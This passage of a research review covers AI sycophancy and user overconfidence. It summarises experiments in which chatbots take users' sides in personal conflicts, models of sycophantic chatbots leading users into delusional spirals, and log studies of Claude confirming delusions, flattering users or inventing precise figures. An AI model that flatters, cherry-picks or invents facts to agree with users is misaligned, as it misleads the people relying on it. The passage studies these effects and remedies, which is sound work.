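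*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person in each dilemma was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

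| Agreeable reply compared with disapproving reply, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

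In the imagined conflicts, people who came to feel more in the right moved away from the forum's verdict, which is at least an outside standard. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and presumably some of the people who came to feel more in the right had good reason to.

These experiments also don't show how an agreeable AI compares with no AI. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving replies could have caused part of each difference, possibly most of it, by making people doubt themselves.

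The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which resembles leaving out the triples that would break Farah's rule. Tone seems to have mattered much less. Making a reply warm or machine-like had no detectable effect on how right people felt, and neither did telling them it came from a human.

Ordinary chatbots often take the user's side in such conflicts too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from the same forum in which the poster had been judged to be in the wrong. On average, the chatbots endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

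### Influence that people don't notice

Farah could protect herself by giving less weight to what an agreeable chatbot tells her, but only if she realises that its examples are slanted. People in the political experiments mostly didn't notice a slant, and saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in the experiments on conflicts often described a chatbot that had taken their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective.

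People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* quotes Dan Jurafsky, who worked with Cheng on the study of conflicts, as saying that users know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. That seems plausible, because users can see a compliment on the screen but can notice a missing counterargument only if they already know it.

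*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared how much an AI influenced people with how much they thought it did. In one experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were going to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large errors in both directions.

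People gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so any change in these estimates came from earlier rounds. With the biased algorithm, people's estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7. With the accurate one, their typical error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot put these changes on a common scale and found that the two algorithms had influenced people equally, although people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more.

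These algorithms weren't sycophantic, since the biased one pushed everyone in the same direction regardless of their views. A sycophantic chatbot pushes people further toward what they already believe, which may be even harder to notice.

### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found in an experiment that ordinary chatbots pushed people away from what they already favoured. The results above would suggest the opposite, and 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome also expected chatbots to push people further towards what they favoured.

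In the experiment, 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. These included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much tax an imaginary person owes. After reading about a decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first discussed it with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbot always had instructions designed to make it behave like ChatGPT, and in half of the discussions it also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

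| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's considerations that supported the user's leaning | None to count | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, but it reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, although for most individual decisions the change could have been due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann called the reduction "depolarization".

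People also became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, such as the one about tax, they became more accurate too, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. On questions of taste or fairness, nobody can tell whether it was justified. But people did not become surer that their first leaning had been right. For example, someone could switch from giving the stranger nothing to giving a dollar and feel more confident in the new decision.

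The ordinary chatbot in the experiment wasn't unusually blunt, so bluntness doesn't explain the result. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some current in September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

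### How the findings could fit together

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from what they compared. Batista and Griffiths compared a default chatbot with random examples, which are ideal for this puzzle but that no one would get by thinking alone. Cheng and colleagues compared agreeing responses with disapproving ones. The political experiments included chatbots without special instructions, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, these had no effect on people's attitudes. Only chatbots instructed to agree or disagree sometimes had an effect.

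The experiments, including Conlon and Schwardmann's, show fairly consistently that making an AI more sycophantic leaves people more attached to their original view. Their results differ on whether people end up more attached to that view than they would have been without any AI. The best evidence so far suggests that they don't after a short conversation with an ordinary chatbot.

One reason may be that an ordinary chatbot tells people many things they didn't know. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and the gap shrank more in conversations where it stated more facts. By contrast, a triple that fits Farah's rule gives her no reason to doubt it.

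People may also correct for the slant. Suppose Farah knows that her chatbot usually gives five arguments for her view and three against. If she hears five and three, she learns only that this is an ordinary case, but if she hears four and four, she should start to doubt her view. Conlon and Schwardmann show with a mathematical model that people who know how sycophantic their AI is can recover the information in its advice, and that sycophancy misleads people only when it exceeds what they expect. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning more if they used AI at least weekly. But frequent users also differ from other people in many other ways. And people call agreeable chatbots unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless they correct for the slant without being aware of it.

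The decisions probably mattered too. Participants had only just read about the tax problem when they said which way they were leaning, so they had little reason to defend their view. Someone who has argued about gun control for twenty years, or hasn't spoken to her brother since Christmas, has much more reason to defend her position. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have a stronger effect on beliefs tied to a person's identity.

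Short experiments also can't show what happens when people keep going back to an agreeable AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask an AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. This shift was associated with feeling understood by the AI, not with feeling more certain. People could therefore hear more agreement over time for reasons that have little to do with certainty.

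### Delusional spirals

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, although he had no history of mental illness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case and reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 like it. That count doesn't show how common such cases are. The researchers built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could lead even a perfectly rational person into a false belief.

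In the model, the user wants to know whether something is true or false, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and starts out at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. In some share of its replies, the chatbot gives whatever supports her opinion best, and makes it up if necessary. In the rest, it passes on one of the two facts at random.
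4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if every reply were a true fact picked at random.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs to hear 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, and counted how often it happened in 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds each.

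Spirals almost never happened with an honest chatbot (the chance was less than 1%, based on the numbers above). With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they happened to half of the users, because the outcome depended entirely on which opinion a user happened to state first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were more common than with the honest chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer.

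Chandra and colleagues then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts, which made spirals rarer but didn't prevent them. Only 40% of facts point towards the falsehood, but a chatbot that can choose between two facts will have at least one such fact 64% of the time. If it favours such facts in more than about 42% of its replies, a user who has become nearly sure of the falsehood will, on average, hear more true facts for it than against it.

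They also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out from its replies how sycophantic it is. She spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an honest chatbot if between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the chatbot agreed with her so often that she noticed and stopped trusting it. For this user, a chatbot that chose which true facts to share was more dangerous than one that made facts up, probably because its slant was harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

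In the model, half of the users came to believe the truth even when the chatbot was always sycophantic and they trusted it completely. The model therefore doesn't imply that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism, although UNU's article describes it that way.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that the user has no source of information except the chatbot and that she treats every reply as new evidence, even if it repeats an earlier one. It starts her belief at 50%, which may suit someone with doubts about a vaccine but not the idea of being trapped in a false universe. Someone who gave that idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more replies for it than against it, instead of the 12 needed when starting at 50%. She would also almost never bring it up, so the chatbot would have few chances to agree with it. The model is therefore better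 at explaining how a suspicion grows than how such a strange one begins.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this holds only for people in the same position as the reasoner. Real people reason less well, but they can ask a friend, and they don't always update their beliefs as strongly as an ideal reasoner would. In the number puzzle, people whose AI confirmed their guesses gained less than ten points of confidence from two triples.

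Spirals could also happen to a small minority even if ordinary chatbots move most people away from their first leaning. If one user in a thousand were susceptible, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include one or two of them, too few to affect the average. And a three-minute conversation would be too short for a spiral to develop.

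## Finding overconfidence in everyday use

If only one user in a thousand is at risk of a delusional spiral, researchers will have to look for these users in everyday use. Overconfidence is much harder to measure there because ordinary chats have no answer key or confidence ratings.

Suppose the water planner asks a chatbot how much water a town uses, reads "12 million litres a day" and types "thanks". She may be 95% sure of the figure and paste it into her plan, or 40% sure and ring the water company. Researchers can't tell from the log how sure she was, and they don't know the true figure either, so they use substitutes for the usual scores.

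### Signs of checking in chat logs

One substitute is to check whether people question what the AI writes. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. Anthropic started with 24 behaviours it considers part of using AI well. Only 11 are visible in a chat, and a Claude model recorded whether each was present.

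About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, people gave the AI more instructions but questioned it less.

| Behaviour | Difference when the AI produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
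| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the AI's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Anthropic suggests three explanations. Polished work may look finished, so people don't think to question it. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Or people may check the work elsewhere, for example by running the program. Only the first would be overconfidence, and which explanation is right can't be determined from the log.

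People who refined their work over several turns were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation for this reason, but any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer conversation. If every user had a 2% chance of questioning the AI's reasoning in each message, this would happen in about 4% of two-message conversations and about 22% of twelve-message ones, a more than fivefold difference between equally critical users.

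Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude* extends the index to more than 50,000 conversations, including some with its coding and office agents. People who had used Claude for longer gave it more examples and clearer instructions, but they didn't evaluate its answers more. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators miss much of the checking people do, because someone who can look at a changed file or run a test doesn't need to type "is this right?".

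Checking AI output outside the chat seems to be common, at least among keen users. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses. About half described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a colleague or another AI. The obstacle to checking that people named most often was their own lack of expertise. A person may therefore leave an answer unchecked even though they know it could be wrong.

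Checking is also a poor guide to how much people trust an AI. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly in technical subjects. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between trusting the chatbot and double-checking was 0.01, with a range from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, so there could be a weak link. The survey measured trust and double-checking with one question each, and people may well exaggerate a habit they think they ought to have.

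Some of the checking that appears in logs is worthless. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes participants who fact-checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A classifier could easily count this as good practice.

### Looking for distorted beliefs

Another approach is to search conversations for false beliefs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They were studying disempowerment, which they define as an AI leaving someone with inaccurate beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't fit the person's own values. The most relevant concept here is "reality distortion potential", which a conversation has if it could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality.

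To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded about 93% of them as irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates.

| Level | What the AI does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Nearly always |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | 1 in 60 |
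| Moderate | Endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |

These levels mostly describe the AI's behaviour. A conversation can be rated "none" even if the user is certain of a conspiracy theory, as long as the AI corrects them, and it can be rated "severe" even if the user privately doesn't believe the AI's flattery.

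The researchers therefore also looked for signs that people had taken on a false belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. Using a classifier, they found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They think the true rate is probably higher, since many people who act on a false belief never come back to tell the chatbot. But the classifier may have raised false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples to test it on.

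The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user. The next most common way was false precision, making exact claims about things nobody could know. In some conversations it put a percentage on someone's hidden romantic feelings, based on their emojis or how quickly they replied to texts. A user who accepts such a figure becomes overprecise, even if they were rightly unsure before.

Moderate and severe ratings were concentrated in personal subjects. Across all three kinds of disempowerment, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received one, compared with less than 1% of those about software. This doesn't show that programmers are more realistic, because the rating model judged factual claims from its own knowledge, under instructions that it needn't research each one, and would probably miss a plausible mistake that it would make itself. For example, it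 could flag a story about secret agents in the neighbour's house, but it might well have accepted that Monica drives a Fiat 500.

The validation is also weaker than it first appears. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of disempowerment and four for related conditions such as vulnerability, so only 50 of the 350 ratings are for reality distortion. Across all seven scales, the model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would pass it on every conversation except the severe ones.

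Satisfaction ratings can't replace a classifier. In a separate sample of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. So did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because people who hold a false belief don't know it's false. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the AI, its users, or which users gave feedback.

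### Asking what people believe and can prove

Surveys can get closer to measuring overconfidence by asking people directly. For *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people at a German campus four maths problems. These ranged in difficulty from finding 20% of 150 to choosing how many units of each of two products a factory should make to earn the most profit. The researchers asked participants whether they would use ChatGPT, whether its answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

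The researchers calculated two gaps. The belief-performance gap is the share of people who believe their answer is correct, minus the share who got it right. The proof-belief gap is the share who say they can prove their answer, minus the share who believe it. A negative proof-belief gap means that some people believe an answer without being able to show it is right, which is useful to know about someone who relies on AI. But this measure can be inflated too, because people only reported that they could prove their answers.

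The largest gap the study reports between belief and performance is 80.8 points, on the factory problem, where 93.8% believed the answer and 13.0% got it right. The 13.0%, and therefore the gap, is almost certainly wrong. Elsewhere the paper reports that 11 of the 23 people (47.8%) solved the problem, which is consistent with its overall total of correct answers. The gap would then be 46 points. With so few people, the 47.8% alone has a margin of error of about 20 points. The two percentages also cover different people, because the share correct includes everyone, while the paper describes measuring belief only among those who consulted ChatGPT.

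The largest proof-belief gap, −16.8 points on a probability problem, may exist only because the two percentages use different totals. In a sample this small, the 88.2% who believed the answer must be 15 people out of 17. The 71.4% who could prove it matches 15 of the 21 people listed for that question. If so, the same number of people believed the answer as could prove it.

Even a careful version of this survey would use the researchers' problems rather than people's own. To study everyday use, researchers could randomly select a few AI answers that each person had recently acted on, then ask the person how likely each answer was to be right and how they could show that it was. Experts could then check the answers. This would be slow and expensive, but it would record both people's confidence and whether the answers were right, which a chat log doesn't. The selection would have to be random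 because people choosing their own examples are likely to remember the answers that went unusually well or badly.

### Planting known errors

Researchers who insert errors into an AI's answers know exactly what users should catch. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible errors into the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4. Seventy-seven people used the chatbot to help them rank items by their usefulness for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers measured over-reliance by how much of the misinformation ended up in people's final work.

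They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to skip the task description, copy whole sections and return to the chatbot's answers repeatedly. People who relied on it less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some of those who over-relied heavily hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the error. In the AI Fluency Index, they could have counted as people who questioned the AI.

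These participants had agreed to take part in a study, had a time limit, and had instructions to use the chatbot. An employer could use the same method on real work. Suppose Dina reviews AI-written summaries of insurance claims, and her employer adds 20 errors to them. She catches 12, or 60%. If she had said she catches 90% of errors, she overestimated herself by about 30 points. With only 20 errors, the margin of error is about 21 points either way.

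The employer can also estimate how many real errors she misses. If she finds 30 real errors in the same summaries, and they are as easy to spot as the planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and she missed about 20. But if the planted errors are easier to spot and she catches only 40% of the real ones, there were 75 and she missed 45. Planted errors therefore need to resemble the AI's own mistakes, which is difficult when nobody has noticed most of those mistakes.

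Planting errors may also make people more careful. If the AI makes an error in one summary out of 100 and the employer plants errors in four more, Dina will come across errors much more often than usual. She may then look harder and seem better at reviewing than she normally is. Telling her about the test in advance would probably have the same effect.

Not telling her raises an ethical problem, because she hasn't agreed to the deception and can't easily refuse to do her job. One compromise is to tell staff that tests happen occasionally, but not when, and to promise not to use the results for discipline. The employer must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. That is feasible for a summary that waits a day for approval, but a planted error in a hospital prescription could reach a patient within minutes. For work like that, old cases or simulations are safer, though people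 may behave differently if they know nothing is at stake.

### Testing the model instead of the user

It is much easier to test how a model responds to overconfident users than to find such users. A researcher can write messages in which a user states a false belief or an inflated view of their own ability, then score whether the model corrects or endorses it. The test of 11 chatbots on Reddit posts about personal conflicts used a similar method, treating the forum's verdict as the correct answer.

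Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user, for example, asks the AI to confirm a claim or to tell them what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They then generated 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a preference model choose the best. Developers use preference models in training to reward replies they expect people to prefer. The share of disempowering choices changed little when the preference model had more replies to choose from. Training a chatbot with such a model would therefore probably not solve the problem.

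A test of inflated self-assessment would also need some users who judge their own skill accurately. If every test message came from a user who boasts of having mastered statistics and attaches a faulty analysis, a model that doubts everybody would get a perfect score. If half of the users attached a sound analysis instead, that model would wrongly doubt that half, and the researcher could see whether a model tells the two groups apart.

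A good score on such a test wouldn't show that real users become more realistic. If a model corrects 90 out of 100 false beliefs but only a third of users accept the correction, 70 people will keep their false belief. Some will rephrase the question until they get an answer they like, or ask a different chatbot. Anthropic notes that people often seek out the replies that mislead them, and concludes that making models less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough. It also says that its safeguards mostly operate on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. A test made of short conversations has the same weakness. To find out whether users have become more realistic, researchers have to measure their beliefs before and after they use the model.

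### Why most alarms can be false

Rare problems are hard to detect even with an accurate classifier. Suppose that one chat in 1,000 involves a seriously distorted belief. A classifier flags 90% of these chats, which is its sensitivity in the medical sense (the share of real cases that a test detects). It correctly leaves alone 99% of the other chats, which is its specificity. In 100,000 chats, the results would be:

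| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No distorted belief | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged chats, or about 8%, involve a distorted belief. A company that warned every flagged user would send about eleven mistaken warnings for each correct one. A researcher who reported the share of flagged chats as the rate of distorted beliefs would get 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

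If the researcher knows the classifier's error rates, she can correct for them. She subtracts the 1% false alarm rate from the 1.089% of chats flagged, leaving 0.089%. Dividing that by 0.89, the difference between the two flagging rates (90% and 1%), gives the true rate of 0.1%. But if she believes the specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%, she will expect more false alarms than there were flags, and conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

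The classifier in the Claude study must be more specific than this one, because it rated only 76 in 100,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion. But at that rate, small differences in specificity still matter. If specificity were 99.99%, about 10 of the 76 would be false alarms. If it were 99.95%, about 50 would be false alarms, and only about 1 in 4,000 conversations would be correctly flagged, rather than 1 in 1,300. Fifty human-rated conversations are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and a random sample would need tens of thousands.

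Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations would be far quicker. If they read 200 and judged that 150 were correctly flagged, about 75% of the classifier's flags would be correct, give or take 6 points. But these are some of the most private conversations people have with a chatbot, so researchers would need the users' permission, and the users who give it may not be typical.

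## What makes users more realistic

Researchers have tried to make people more realistic before they see an AI's advice, while they consider it, and after they have decided. They have also tried teaching people about AI and changing the AI itself. Only making people less confident isn't enough, because someone who rejects good advice has also misjudged the AI.

### Answering first

The simplest remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and make people think. Doctors and pilots use similar measures, such as checklists. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective ones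 frustrating.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) point to other studies in which answering first may have made people more accurate only because they then accepted more of the AI's advice, right or wrong. Answering first can also make people reject good advice, if they feel they have to defend a poor answer.

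### Practising self-assessment

People can also practise judging their own accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma et al., 2024) compared three exercises for this. Its 241 participants predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles, without AI, and rated their confidence in each prediction. A control group did no exercise.

| Exercise | Accuracy, compared with control | Calibration, compared with control | Cost |
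|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite: giving reasons why the prediction might be wrong | Better | Better | More mental effort |
| Thinking in bets: staking 0 to 10 imaginary coins on the prediction | Better | No clear difference | No clear cost |
| Feedback: making 20 extra predictions beforehand and learning the results | Better | Better | An extra session |

The control group had the worst calibration, but its members considered their own confidence more appropriate than people in the first and third groups considered theirs. People who need such an exercise may therefore not realise it.

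Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback session with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The 57 people who had the session rejected less good advice than the 60 who didn't, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how much bad advice they accepted. The session also made people more inclined to follow whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

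The session may have helped mainly by teaching people the task. They had seen the answers to 20 extra problems, and their own predictions were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. The measure of under-reliance ignored these first answers, so better first answers would have improved it too. When Ma and colleagues looked only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the session made no clear difference to accuracy.

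Cau and Spano gave a similar session to all 159 people in their main study. Those who then worked without AI were no more accurate or better calibrated than during the session. Those who worked with AI improved, but largely by adopting its predictions and confidence. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't show exactly what the session did. Still, telling people they are overconfident doesn't seem to be enough.

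Twenty predictions are also too few to show reliably that someone is overconfident. Suppose a course labels people miscalibrated if their average confidence and success rate differ by more than five points over 20 questions. A perfectly calibrated person who is 70% confident every time would get that label about 47% of the time by chance.

### Pauses and locked features

Making people wait takes less effort than an exercise, but they may not use the time to think. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested pauses that depended on how much people trusted the AI. For each of 30 science questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

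When trust was above 8, one group had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice and was asked to consider it carefully. This reduced over-reliance. When trust was below 5, another group saw the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, which was meant to make them take it more seriously. It didn't help. One plausible reason is that people had no advice to think about yet, but the delays also differed in purpose and in the level of trust, so comparing them can't confirm this. Each group had only about 30 people.

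Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing people arguments in a small test with the language model Llama 3.1. People with high trust saw an argument for the other answer, when the model had produced one, and people with low trust saw an argument for the model's answer. At high trust, people accepted 42% of wrong advice with the arguments, compared with 56% without them. At low trust, they rejected 44% of right advice with the arguments, compared with 65% without them. In an earlier experiment with a simulated AI, arguments against its advice were less useful when people saw them every time.

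The main difficulty is knowing when to intervene. Participants had to report their trust after every question, which few people would tolerate in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but their best estimate correlated with the reported trust at only 0.51. High trust may also be reasonable if the AI is much better at the task than the person.

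Another approach locks a feature until people have done some thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third began with a tutoring version and could switch to the ordinary one only after writing down a position and a claim to support it. For the fourth, the ordinary version unlocked after the same amount of time as it had for someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written.

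| | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by writing | Unlocked by timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People copied less in both groups that had to wait, so the requirement to write first can't explain the drop. The tutoring version could explain it, since both groups sent it more than three quarters of their messages, and about half of those who unlocked the ordinary version never sent that version a message.

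Without help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, half of which contained a mistake. People who had to write first were faster than the other two groups with AI. They were about as accurate as the timer group, and better at naming the kind of mistake. But across all the groups, people caught only 49% of the flawed passages. People who had to write first spent longer on the essay and found it more effortful than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the two tasks together didn't take clearly longer.

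The timer comparison has two problems. Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members finished without the ordinary version unlocking, 14 of them because of a software fault.

Each task probably has an ideal response delay. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on chatbots in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much.

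### Showing the AI's confidence

Unlike a pause, an AI's displayed confidence can show people which answers to doubt. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence had this effect. A number or a label shows confidence even more directly.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered alone, saw the answer of a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. On 8 puzzles the label was helpful, meaning that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On 7 it was misleading, and on the other 5 the confidence was medium. (Fregosi and colleagues call this calibration, but it is closer to sensitivity as the term is used here.)

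After seeing the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Everyone saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of this gap. The odds published in the paper imply roughly the following:

| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Failed to adopt a right answer from the AI |
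|---|---|---|
| High | 33% | 37% |
| Medium | 7% | 58% |
| Low | 12% | 80% |

People relied heavily on the labels. A high-confidence label made them more likely to accept a wrong answer, and a low-confidence label made them reject most correct answers. So confidence labels can cause both kinds of error if they aren't informative.

People are bad at noticing when an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI noticed. The group with the overconfident AI misused its advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated.

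A less accurate AI can help a user more than a more accurate one if its confidence shows when it is right. Suppose Hana answers 100 questions and is right 55% of the time on any kind of question. One AI gets 66 right, but shows the same confidence every time. The best she can do is copy it and get 66. Another AI gets only 55 right, but is always confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. If she copies its 55 confident answers and uses her own judgement on the other 45, she gets about 25 of those right, for a total of about 80.

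Li and Steyvers worked out the general case. Hana should follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its displayed confidence, is higher than her own. If h is her chance of being right and θ is the AI's accuracy, the best accuracy she can reach is

θ[1 − Φ(r)] + h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)], where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

Here d is the difference between the AI's average confidence on right answers and its average confidence on wrong ones, in standard deviations, after a transformation that makes the two distributions bell-shaped. It corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2). The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The first part of the formula counts the right AI answers she follows, and the second counts the questions she gets right by keeping her own answer.

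Li and Steyvers then tested this with 110 people, who had to say which of four colours was most common among moving dots. On their own, people were right about 55% of the time. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. The second-to-last column below shows the formula's result for someone who, like Hana, is right 55% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Best possible joint accuracy | Measured joint accuracy |
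|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People with the least accurate AI did as well as or better than everyone else, because they knew when to ignore it. (Small excesses over the "best possible" figure are unsurprising, since people differed in skill and had a better idea of some answers than others.)

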